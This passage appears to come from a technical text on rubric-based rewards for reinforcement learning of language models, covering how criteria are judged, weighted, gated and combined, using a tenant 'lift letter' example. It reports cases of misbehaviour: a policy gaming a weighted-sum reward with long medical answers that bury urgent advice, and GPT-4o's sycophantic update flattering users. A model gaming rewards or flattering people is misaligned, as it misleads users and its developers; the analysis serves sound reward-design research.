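Zhang gave language models a question, a reference answer and a second answer, and asked whether the reference supported the second answer fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left something out counted as partly supported. The answers came from three datasets, with 400 from each. ASQA has ambiguous questions, and a good answer has to cover several readings. QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The table gives the range of accuracy across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, the three models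 used as judges.

| What the judge did | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims and checked each one | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% | 96.3–97.8% |
| Judged the whole answer with a detailed rubric | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Split the reference into claims and looked for each one | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% | 95.5–98.5% |

Judging the whole answer beat splitting the answer into claims on the two datasets where completeness mattered. A judge that checks an answer claim by claim can find that every claim is true without considering what is missing. Splitting the answer was fairly good at catching misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where the problem was a false claim. But splitting the reference worked much better than either method on ASQA. GPT-4.1 recognized 87% of the incomplete answers there when it split the reference, compared with only 16% when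 it split the answer.

A rubric like the one for the lift letter resembles a split reference, because it lists what the response should contain. A judge that listed the claims in a letter that never mentions the stairs could approve all of them, but a judge working through the rubric would look for the missing help at check B. Splitting therefore helps a judge notice when a response leaves out something on the list, but not something the list's author also forgot.

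Zhang's test favours splitting the reference because the incomplete answers contained only half of the reference's items, so looking for each item is almost the same as checking how Zhang made the labels. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that the original labels treated as incomplete. With the hand labels, splitting the answer did slightly better than judging it whole, and splitting the reference did worst. The differences were only a few answers, but they illustrate how a strict list can penalize a good response for omitting something inessential.

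Some kinds of quality may not split well into separate checks. In JudgmentBench, a study of expert legal work by Chen and colleagues, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the true quality ranking, while direct comparisons between pairs of responses reached 0.908. Legal writing depends heavily on how arguments fit together, which may explain part of the gap, though poorly chosen criteria could also produce it.

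For the lift letter, the developers could keep the five checks and separately ask the judge whether a tenant who read the letter once would know what to do. This question is vaguer than any of the checks, but a judge trying to answer it might notice that the porter arrives three days after the lift reopens.

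## Weighting the checks and combining them into one reward

Two of the earlier letters show what can go wrong when a rubric is reduced to a single number. The courteous letter meets every check except B, help for people who cannot use the stairs. The brusque letter meets only A and B. The table shows their scores under three ways of combining the checks.

| Aggregation | Courteous letter | Brusque letter |
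|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Equal weights | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Original weights, with A and B compulsory | 0 | 0.6 |

With the original weights, training favours the letter that ignores the tenants most affected by the closure, even though no check has a higher weight than B. Equal weights widen the gap. If a letter earns no reward unless it meets both A and B, the brusque letter scores higher. A developer could argue for either ranking, since neither letter is good, but the ranking depends on the weights and the rule for combining the checks as well as on the checks themselves.

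### What a weight claims

The rubric gives help with the stairs a weight of 3, a contact a weight of 2, and courtesy a weight of 1. These weights imply that the help matters three times as much as courtesy. In a weighted sum, they also imply that a contact and a courteous tone together fully make up for leaving out the help. The housing manager might well agree that help matters more than courtesy without accepting that tradeoff.

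The weighted-sum version of Gunjal and colleagues' method allows a similar trade-off. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. A response could therefore miss an essential criterion and recover all of the lost reward by meeting one important criterion and one optional one.

The developers of the lift letter could raise the weight of B. The courteous letter meets C, D and E, which the brusque letter fails, and these have a combined weight of 4. B therefore needs a weight above 4 for the brusque letter to win. With a weight of 5, the brusque letter scores 0.67 and the courteous one 0.58. But if the developers later add three minor checks that a courteous letter tends to meet, the courteous letter could score higher again, even though the developers' view of B hasn't changed.

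Aich and colleagues propose a measure of this problem called failure score retention. It is the share of the full score that a response keeps after failing one core criterion and meeting everything else, where a core criterion is one that most of an expert panel calls essential. The measure takes the worst case, which is the core criterion with the lowest weight. If all weights are positive,

failure score retention = 1 − (lowest weight of a core criterion) / (sum of all weights)

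If A and B are the core criteria, the lift rubric's retention is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. With equal weights it is 0.8.

The 60 expert-written rubrics that Aich and colleagues examined had an average retention of 0.95, so a response could fail something that the panel (GPT-5.5 playing five experts) considered essential and still keep about 95% of the score. Length explains some of this, since any rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria has a retention of 0.95, however sensible it is. Retention can also move in the wrong direction. Raising B's weight to 5 lowers the courteous letter's score, but raises the rubric's retention to 0.75 because A has a smaller share of the total.

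### Letting the judge combine the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Their alternative, implicit aggregation, is the method from the HealthBench experiment described earlier, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating:

r = f(prompt, response, rubric)

Here f is the judge itself. Implicit aggregation gave the paper's best results overall. The paper describes fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret, but hard to tune and sometimes brittle.

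The judge can account for things that a fixed sum can't. It might decide that leaving out help with the stairs spoils an otherwise good letter, or that running three words over the limit hardly matters. But nobody has written down the trade-offs it makes, so if it gives the courteous letter 6 out of 10, the developers can't calculate how much the missing help lowered the score, and they don't know whether the judge will treat the same omission similarly in the next letter.

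The judge also sees each criterion's importance label, but the labels may not have contributed much. In one test, a policy trained with rubrics without labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for one trained with the full rubrics. The 1.6-point difference is probably too small to show that labels do harm, but it gives no reason to think they help.

### Compulsory criteria and vetoes

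Developers who want to rule out an exchange can make a criterion compulsory. Yu and colleagues do this for questions about images by multiplying the weighted sum by a gate g:

r = g × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ)

The weights add up to 1. The gate is 0 if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, and 1 otherwise. For example, a letter might say that the lift will close "from Monday" and that tenants can "ring us about the stairs". If the judge gives the letter half credit for both A and B, it gets no reward. A second gate also removes the reward from responses that get stuck repeating themselves or mix languages.

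A veto applies the same idea to faults. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, also train models on images, and combine a reward for the final answer with a rubric reward:

R = α·R_answer + (1 − α)·R_rubric

If the judge confirms that the response contains a listed fault, both parts become 0. Suppose a letter meets all five lift checks but gives the wrong telephone number, which the developers have listed as a fault. This veto lowers the reward from 1.0 to 0, whereas a weight of −1 would lower it only to 0.9.

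Gates and vetoes increase the effect of the judge's mistakes on the reward. If the judge wrongly rejects B in a perfect letter, a weighted sum still gives 0.7, but a gate gives 0. Gates and vetoes are therefore safest for criteria that are both essential and easy to verify. A program can check the dates against the correct ones, which makes A a good candidate. B matters at least as much, but people can disagree about whether an offer of help is adequate. A policy that rarely meets the compulsory criteria will also get 0 for most of its letters, so it may have little to learn from.

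### Groups that must hold together

Conjunctive groups are a compromise between a sum and a gate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in it. Write W for the total weight of the criteria in a group and G for the verdict on the group, which is 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise. With K groups,

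r = (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + … + W_K·G_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

If the developers put A and B in one group and C, D and E in another, the courteous letter scores 0.4 and the brusque letter 0.6. But they could just as reasonably group A, B and C as the things a tenant needs to know, and D and E as style. The courteous letter then scores 0.2 and the brusque letter 0, because it gives no contact. So choosing the groups also involves judgments about importance, and these are less visible than the weights.

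Grouping checks also shifts the incentive toward whichever check is most often missing from an otherwise complete group. Suppose the policy gives the dates in 90% of letters and offers help with the stairs in 20%, independently of each other. In a weighted sum where each check has a weight of 3 out of 10, one more percentage point on either raises the expected reward by 0.003. If the two checks instead form a group with a weight of 6 out of 10, the group's expected reward is 0.6 times the probability that both hold. One more point on the dates then raises it by 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0012, and one more point on the stairs raises it by 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0054.

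ProRubric, the paper's full method, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause. This clause names something that cancels the group's credit, whatever else the response contains, such as advice that delays urgent care in medicine or, for the letter, perhaps burying the dates under a history of the lift. The method still adds the groups' scores together, so a response can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

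### Correcting weights for overlap

People set the weights in these examples by judgment, but developers can also estimate them. One reason to estimate them is that overlapping checks count the same merit more than once. An earlier section treated this overlap as a reason to delete a criterion, but a developer can instead keep the criterion and give it less weight.

The ratio that Shen and colleagues used to bound a rubric's errors gives a way to do this. That ratio is highest when the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ again stands for the checks' edges and Σ for the covariances of their errors. Since developers seldom know the edges, Shen and colleagues use "whitened uniform" weights, which need only the correlations between verdicts:

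w ∝ Σ^(−1/2)·1

The 1 stands for a list of ones, so all checks would have equal weights if none of them were correlated. Suppose a rubric has check B and two near-identical checks for a contact, whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0 with B. With equal weights, the two contact checks make up 67% of the reward. The whitened uniform weights that Shen and colleagues chose reduce this to 59%, which removes only part of the double counting. Using Σ⁻¹ instead would reduce it to 51%, close to the 50% that a single contact check would get.

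Correlation doesn't measure importance, however. If most letters that meet A also meet B, the correction will reduce the weights of the two most important checks in the rubric.

### Estimating importance from comparisons

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate the importance of each criterion directly. They doubt that a language model can assign sensible numbers to a whole list at once, so they show it two criteria at a time and ask which matters more for the prompt. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it chooses the same criterion both times.

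The answers fill a table in which the entry for criteria i and j is α if i matters more, 1/α if j does, and 1 if neither does. Call this table M. The weights are the solution of

M·w = λ·w

where λ is the largest number for which a solution exists (the table's largest eigenvalue). If one set of weights can reproduce every comparison, this solution finds it. Otherwise it is a compromise, and if the answers contradict each other too much, the model compares all the pairs again.

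Suppose a model ranks A and B as equally important, followed by C, then D and E, which are also tied. With α = 2, the weights are about 0.28 each for A and B, 0.19 for C, and 0.12 each for D and E. The courteous letter still wins, by 0.72 to 0.57. With α = 4, the brusque letter wins by 0.71 to 0.65. The comparisons only determine the order of the criteria, so the developer has to decide how much the weights differ by choosing α.

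Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of paired responses, using the same criteria and verdicts for every weighting method. The table shows how often the rubric favoured the preferred response.

| Test set | Equal weights | Corrected for correlation | Estimated importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
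| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Weighting by estimated importance scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than equal weights and beat the correlation correction in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. These results somewhat favor estimated importance, because Yang and colleagues chose α and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each test set. Simply asking the model for weights did worse than equal weights on the two chat sets.

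They also trained three policies with these rewards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.1% before training, 33.8% after training with equal weights, 36.5% with the correlation correction and 37.7% with estimated importance. The four results were in the same order for the other two policies.

### When equal weights have unequal effects

Even well-chosen weights may not have the intended effect if the judge gives continuous scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for responses that don't. The effect of meeting a criterion is its weight multiplied by its gain.

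For example, a judge might give letters under 200 words an average of 0.95 on check E and longer ones 0.05, a difference of 0.9. Its scores on check B might be closer together, averaging 0.60 for letters that offer help and 0.35 for those that don't, a difference of 0.25. Multiplied by the weights, the differences are 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 for B and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for E. The word limit therefore affects the reward more than the offer of help, although B has three times the weight.

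Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues tried this using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. A criterion with a small gain is often hard to judge, so stretching its scores also magnifies the errors in them.

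One method limits extreme scores. For each group of responses, it finds the typical low and high scores across all criteria, and moves any score outside that range to the nearest end. This produced the best rankings in the main tests, though often by small margins. Rankings were judged against the order given by the number of criteria each response meets, so these tests don't measure whether the criteria deserve equal weights.

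The effect was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts, with three runs per method. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores, and 52.2 after training on the limited scores.

### What a weighted sum does to medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most direct evidence about compensation in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate, physician-agreed criteria that assess whether the response gets the main decision right for that patient. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

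In one case, a user writes only "My baby has a fever". The trained policy replies with about 10,900 characters and fails both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

Before training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore raise its reward by leaving out the most important recommendation and naming one more relevant item.

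They then trained more policies on the same prompts, changing one part of the reward at a time. The results are averages of three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
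| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights or shortening the answers made little difference, but changing the rule for combining the criteria, without rewording any of them, recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points that appropriateness had lost. This is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the damage, though not all of it. The researchers attribute the rest to ProRubric still adding up its groups, so extra material still raises the reward. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

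The results also don't show that conjunctive groups are necessary. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group reached 36.3, and a single overall rating did as well as ProRubric in medicine. In science, however, using conjunctive groups or an overall rating with the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

The effect varied widely by task. By a similar measure, training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. The lift letter is a writing task, so a weighted sum may do less harm there than the medical results suggest. However, B resembles a triage decision because other merits can't really replace it.

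### Fixed responses and training

Qian and colleagues reached a quite different conclusion in October 2026. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, combined them in four ways, and measured how often each way favoured the preferred response in a pair.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1-405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Weighted average, corrected for correlation | 72.2% | 73.3% |
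| Weighted average within a hierarchy | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Hierarchy, corrected for correlation | 72.5% | 71.3% |

No rule for combining the scores was consistently better than the plain weighted average, and the paper concludes that a rubric's effectiveness depends more on its criteria than on the choice of rule.

One explanation for the disagreement is that some results come from scoring existing responses and others from training. In a typical pair of existing responses, the better one often does better on most criteria, so any sensible rule will pick it. In training, the model can learn to routinely make a trade-off that the rule rewards, even if that trade-off is rare in existing responses. GRPO also uses the size of the differences between rewards, while pairwise accuracy depends only on their order. With the judge that Fan and colleagues used in training, limiting extreme scores raised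 pairwise accuracy on one dataset only from 93.4% to 94.0%, but the same change in training raised the WritingBench score by 6.4 points. The datasets differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Another explanation is that all four of Qian and colleagues' rules let strengths make up for weaknesses. None has a compulsory criterion, a veto or a group of criteria that must all be met. Their plain weighted average also starts from importance scores of 1 to 5, so it is a stronger baseline than the equal weights Yang and colleagues improved on. The edited answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* revealed the bad incentive without any training because the researchers had built the exchange into them.

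So the difference between fixed responses and training probably matters, but these studies can't show how much of the disagreement it explains. Qian and colleagues also trained policies, but to compare sources of rubrics. To find out, a study would need to test the same compensating and non-compensating rules on fixed pairs and then train a policy with each. Until then, developers shouldn't assume that two rules with similar accuracy on existing pairs are interchangeable in training.

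### An added reward at OpenAI

Combining rewards can also go wrong when developers add a new signal to several that already work. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which probably amplified the effect. This was an early assessment,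 and OpenAI didn't publish the weights or an experiment isolating the new reward.

This can happen in a weighted sum without anyone deciding to care less about the original goal. Suppose the developers in the lift letter example have raised B's weight to 5, so the brusque letter wins by 0.67 to 0.58. They then add tenants' approval as a sixth signal with a weight of 3. Most tenants can use the stairs and prefer the courteous letter, so only that letter gets the 3 extra points. It now scores 10/15, or 0.67, while the brusque letter scores 8/15, or 0.53. B's weight is still 5, but its share of the total weight has fallen from 42% to 33%, and the courteous letter wins again despite offering no help to people who cannot use the stairs.

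## How finely the reward separates one response from another

GRPO uses rewards only to compare responses to the same prompt, however developers combine the checks. If every letter in a group gets 0.7, the policy learns nothing from that group, just as if every letter got 0. A useful reward therefore has to give different scores to letters that differ in quality and rank them sensibly.

### Four letters and their advantages

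GRPO turns each reward r into a group-relative advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy writes four letters about the lift:

| Checks the letter meets | Reward from one check, "meets all five" | Reward from the weighted rubric | Advantage with the weighted rubric |
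|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, E | 0 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.3 | −1.60 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.8 | 1.07 |

With the single check, all four letters get 0, so there is no update, even though the last letter is much more useful than the third. The weighted rewards have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.19. Training on them strongly discourages the letter that gives only the dates and encourages the one that also offers help with the stairs and a contact.

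All four letters give the dates, so check A adds the same amount to every reward. Removing it changes the rewards to 0.57, 0.43, 0 and 0.71 but not the advantages. Raising its weight from 3 to 30 would not change the advantages either.

### Reward levels and ties

Five yes-or-no checks can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns of verdicts, but only 11 different rewards with the lift rubric's weights (0 to 1 in steps of 0.1) and only 6 with equal weights. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a rubric gives a response more ways to be partly right than a pass-or-fail grade does. They add that the number of reward levels matches the number of patterns only when every pattern has a different total.

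In the lift rubric, five different combinations of criteria score 0.6. For example, a letter that meets only A and B scores the same as one that meets only A, C and D. GRPO therefore gives both letters the same advantage, even though only one offers help with the stairs. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that this happens whenever developers add up the rewards before standardizing them.

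Weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 would eliminate ties, but a letter that met only the first check would then score higher than one that met the other four, which few developers would want. The conjunctive groups from the previous section create more ties. If A and B form one group and C, D and E another, there are only four possible rewards. A letter that meets A and B then gains nothing from adding a contact unless it is also courteous and short.

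### Criteria that every response meets or misses

*RuACT* (2026) measured how often a criterion fails to separate the responses in a group. While training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, the researchers recorded 122,768 combinations of a prompt and a criterion. In 25.19% of them, no response met the criterion, and in 35.69% every response did. The criterion therefore separated responses in only about 39% of the combinations, and this share stayed nearly constant during training.

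*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, across 12 combinations of dataset and model, between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group.

Changing the weight of an idle criterion can't help, as check A illustrates, but the criterion may still be useful. *RuACT* took 100 cases where no response had met a criterion and added that criterion to the prompt, which raised the share of responses meeting it from 1.13% to 91.25%. The model could usually meet these criteria but rarely did so unprompted. Generating more responses was much less effective, with only 21% of such criteria met even once in 64 attempts.

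In 71% of the cases where all the responses met a criterion, a separate model asked to rate how well each response met it found differences. For example, four letters could all pass as courteous while ranging from barely polite to warm. Developers can split such criteria into narrower ones, as Recursive Rubric Decomposition does, or replace them during training.

Sometimes every response in a group gets the same reward. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, examined a set-up in which Qwen3-8B alternately learned to write responses and rubrics, and a judge gave each response one rating after reading the rubric. At different points in training, between 27% and 44% of groups had identical rewards. They point out that the rubric may be missing real differences or the responses may be nearly identical. If the four letters are close copies, a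 finer rubric won't help much, and the policy needs to write more varied letters.

### Rewards from item response theory

Exam designers have long dealt with a similar problem, because two students can get the same total by answering different questions. Item response theory treats each answer as evidence about a student's underlying ability. Yazdani and colleagues apply this to rubrics by assuming that each response has a quality z. Each criterion j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which sets how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with quality:

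P(response meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a response whose quality equals a criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting that criterion. A small network, updated during training, predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, given a normal prior on quality centered at 0.

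Surprising verdicts influence the quality estimate most. If a response of a given quality has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, a pass raises the estimate nine times as strongly as a failure lowers it.

For example, a letter that meets A, B and D and one that meets A, B and E both score 0.7 with the original weights. Suppose the dates and courtesy are easy (difficulty −1), a contact is average (0), and the word limit and help with the stairs are hard (1). If every discrimination and the assumed variance of quality are 1, the courteous letter gets about 0.29 and the short one about 0.23. The courteous letter scores higher because failing an easy check is stronger evidence of low quality here than passing a hard one is of high quality.

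In all 12 combinations of dataset and model, this method produced 2% to 58% fewer ties than a weighted sum. It also increased the share of reward variance that came from differences between responses to the same prompt, which is the only variance GRPO uses. The table shows the results for groups of eight responses on two datasets.

| Dataset and reward | Tied pairs | Share of variance within prompts |
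|---|---|---|
| Medical, weighted sum | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Medical, item response theory | 3.6% | 17.5% |
| Science, weighted sum | 20.6% | 17.6% |
| Science, item response theory | 19.1% | 24.1% |

The benefits in training were less consistent. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with this reward than with a weighted sum. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yazdani and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so even the 1.7-point gain is fairly weak evidence.

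The same estimates can show which criteria are worth judging. When the researchers used them to choose half of the criteria, Qwen3.5-4B's average stayed within 0.1 points of its average under ordinary training, where every criterion was judged. Judging was the slowest part of training, so judging only half of the criteria cut the time per step by about a quarter on the medical and science datasets.

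An important drawback is that the rubric's weights no longer affect the reward. With the difficulties above, the letter that meets everything except B gets 0.79 and the brusque letter that meets only A and B gets −0.20, and raising B's weight would not change either number. The method also assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality, which is doubtful when completeness makes a letter longer. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities for rubrics with trade-offs like this.

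### When finer differences mislead

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it enlarges small differences. Suppose four letters are equally good, but slight variations in the judge's scores give them rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69. Their advantages are 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41. The second letter is reinforced more strongly than the best letter in the earlier example, even though its reward is only 0.01 above the average. Rounding the rewards to the nearest tenth would make all four letters tie, which is the right result here, but it would also hide a real difference of the same size.

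In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this noise by ignoring a criterion's scores when they barely vary within a group. They train models to search for information, so the best threshold for variation could be quite different for letters or medical advice.

Separating responses more finely can also make their ranking worse. *RuACT* split criteria that every response met into narrower checks, then compared the resulting rewards with a separate model's judgments of quality. It also tested a shuffled version in which the narrower checks no longer matched the original criteria.

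| Criteria in the reward | Pairs of responses with different rewards | Agreement with the separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 65.92% | 57.74% |
| With narrower checks | 88.85% | 60.77% |
| With shuffled narrower checks | 90.44% | 53.62% |

Tied pairs count as half right, so 50% is chance. The shuffled checks separated the most pairs but produced the worst order. By a rough calculation, the reward correctly ordered about 62% of the pairs it separated, whether it used the original criteria or the matching narrower checks. These narrower checks seem to have helped by separating more pairs, without ordering them more accurately.

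In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to rate two answers to a maths or coding problem, using either a coarse scale of four ratings or a finer one of whole numbers from 0 to 10. On the kind of problem it had trained on, average accuracy was 56% with the coarse scale and 37% with the fine one. On the other kind, it was 53% and 50%. The share of problems that the model got right at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed.

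The reward in this experiment came from known correct answers, so a noisy judge can't explain the result. Garg and colleagues think small partial credits gave the model too weak a signal. The model also had to use the scale itself, and it may be easier to choose among four ratings than among more. The experiment is a good reason to test a coarse scale, but it doesn't show that a judge of open-ended writing should use one.

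Graded rewards can also reinforce the least bad response in a bad group. If four letters score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, although it may only give the dates. With the single check "meets all five", it would not be reinforced. In one batch from early in training, Garg and colleagues found that 18% of the model's outputs were wrong but had positive advantages. Their remedy replaces the group average with a minimum standard whenever the average falls below it. This makes sense for coding problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. For a letter, learning to include the dates may be useful progress, and someone would have to choose the minimum.

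### Averaging out a judge's errors

Bhattarai and colleagues argue that separate criteria also make the reward less noisy. Suppose the judge's error on each criterion has an average of zero and a variance of τ², and the errors are independent. The variance of the error in the reward is then τ²/M, where

M = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With k equal weights, M is k. For the lift rubric, M is 10²/(9 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1), or about 4.2, so the unequal weights lose some of the benefit of having five checks. If the error on each check has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.10. For a single overall rating as noisy as one check, it would be 0.2.

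This is a derivation rather than a measurement. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that averaging doesn't remove shared errors. If the errors on any two lift checks had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 0.16 instead of 0.10, and adding checks could not reduce it below 0.14. A judge that scores every letter too high by the same amount does little harm, because GRPO subtracts the average. But if it gives extra credit to confident letters on every check, adding checks won't remove the bias.

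Random variation may already be small with a strong judge. When Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same responses three times, only 1.27% of its verdicts differed from the majority. This figure doesn't measure mistakes that the judge repeats each time.

Extra checks can also dilute real differences. Suppose two letters differ on only one check, all checks have equal weight, and the error on each has a standard deviation of 0.2. With 4 checks, the gap between the letters' rewards is 0.25, and the error in each reward has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 16 checks, the gap is about 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The error halves but the gap falls to a quarter of its size, so noise is more likely to reverse the letters' order. The extra checks help only if the letters also differ on some of them. In the *RuACT* experiment, most criteria didn't separate the responses in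 a group.

### Which part of the response to change

Even a detailed rubric usually produces a single advantage for the whole response. The letter that meets everything except B gets 0.53, and that number alone doesn't show that help with the stairs is missing.

Some recent methods combine the criteria later. *GDPO* (2026) standardizes each reward within the group, sums the results, and then standardizes the sums across the training batch. *Decomposer* (2026) gives a weighted version. If the four letters from the first example made up the whole batch, their advantages would be 0.64, −0.04, −1.61 and 1.00, instead of 0.53, 0, −1.60 and 1.07. The first letter gains because it is the only one to meet D and E, and standardizing gives rare successes more influence.

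Suppose half the letters are courteous but long and the other half are short but curt. Checks D and E then cancel out, so the totals have very little spread. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes how dividing by such a small spread turns noise into large advantages. Standardizing each reward before adding them up can prevent this.

But *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that standardizing each check separately still implicitly weights the checks. In a group of eight letters, a check that only one letter meets has about 1.5 times the effect of an equally weighted check that four letters meet, even if the judge gave that single pass by mistake. Each letter also still gets only one advantage for all its words.

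An older approach attaches rewards to particular parts of the text. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people mark faulty passages in answers and label each error by type. They trained separate reward models for different error types and applied the reward for factual errors sentence by sentence. For the lift letter, a wrong date could lower the reward for the sentence containing it without affecting the reward for the offer of a porter. Omissions are harder to handle, because a letter that never mentions the stairs has no faulty passage to mark. Wu and colleagues scored missing information for the whole answer.

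*RuACT* addresses omissions by showing a copy of the model up to three criteria that none of the responses met. The copy then reads the best ordinary response and predicts, at each point, what should come next. Training moves the policy toward these predictions without showing it the criteria. If the criterion is help with the stairs, the copy might predict a sentence about a porter just after the dates, where the original letter moved on to something else.

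Adding this to GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's average on four medical and science benchmarks from 56.52% to 57.59%. The researchers used the predictions only when a response written with the criteria in view scored higher overall than every ordinary response. This happened in 44.86% of attempts in their full method.

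## What a decomposed reward lets people inspect

GRPO uses only the total reward, but developers can also keep the weights and verdicts behind it. The weights show what the reward counts and how much. The verdicts on a response show why it got its score, and verdicts collected over a training run show which criteria the policy is meeting more or less often.

### The standard, the verdicts and the training run

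Anyone who reads the lift rubric can work out that 80% of the reward depends on completeness, 10% on tone and 10% on brevity. A tenants' association could object to those weights before training begins. With a reward model, the association would have to guess the standard from scores on test letters. A judge that reads the rubric and returns one rating is only partly open to inspection, because people can read the criteria but the judge may trade them off "without an audit trail" (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026).

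For individual verdicts, Bhattarai and colleagues point out that a weighted sum lets developers split the difference between two rewards exactly. If W is the total weight, the difference between responses a and b is

r(a) − r(b) = [w₁(v₁(a) − v₁(b)) + … + wₖ(vₖ(a) − vₖ(b))] / W

The courteous letter from earlier scores 0.7 and the brusque one 0.6. Relative to the brusque letter, it gains 0.2 for the contact, 0.1 for tone and 0.1 for length, and loses 0.3 because it offers no help with the stairs. Overall ratings of 7 and 6 out of 10 would rank the letters in the same order, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the higher-rated letter left out the help.

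Pass rates do something similar for a whole training run. The figures in this table are invented.

| Check | Weight | Pass rate before training | Pass rate after training | Effect on average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dates | 3 | 70% | 95% | +0.075 |
| B: help with the stairs | 3 | 40% | 30% | −0.030 |
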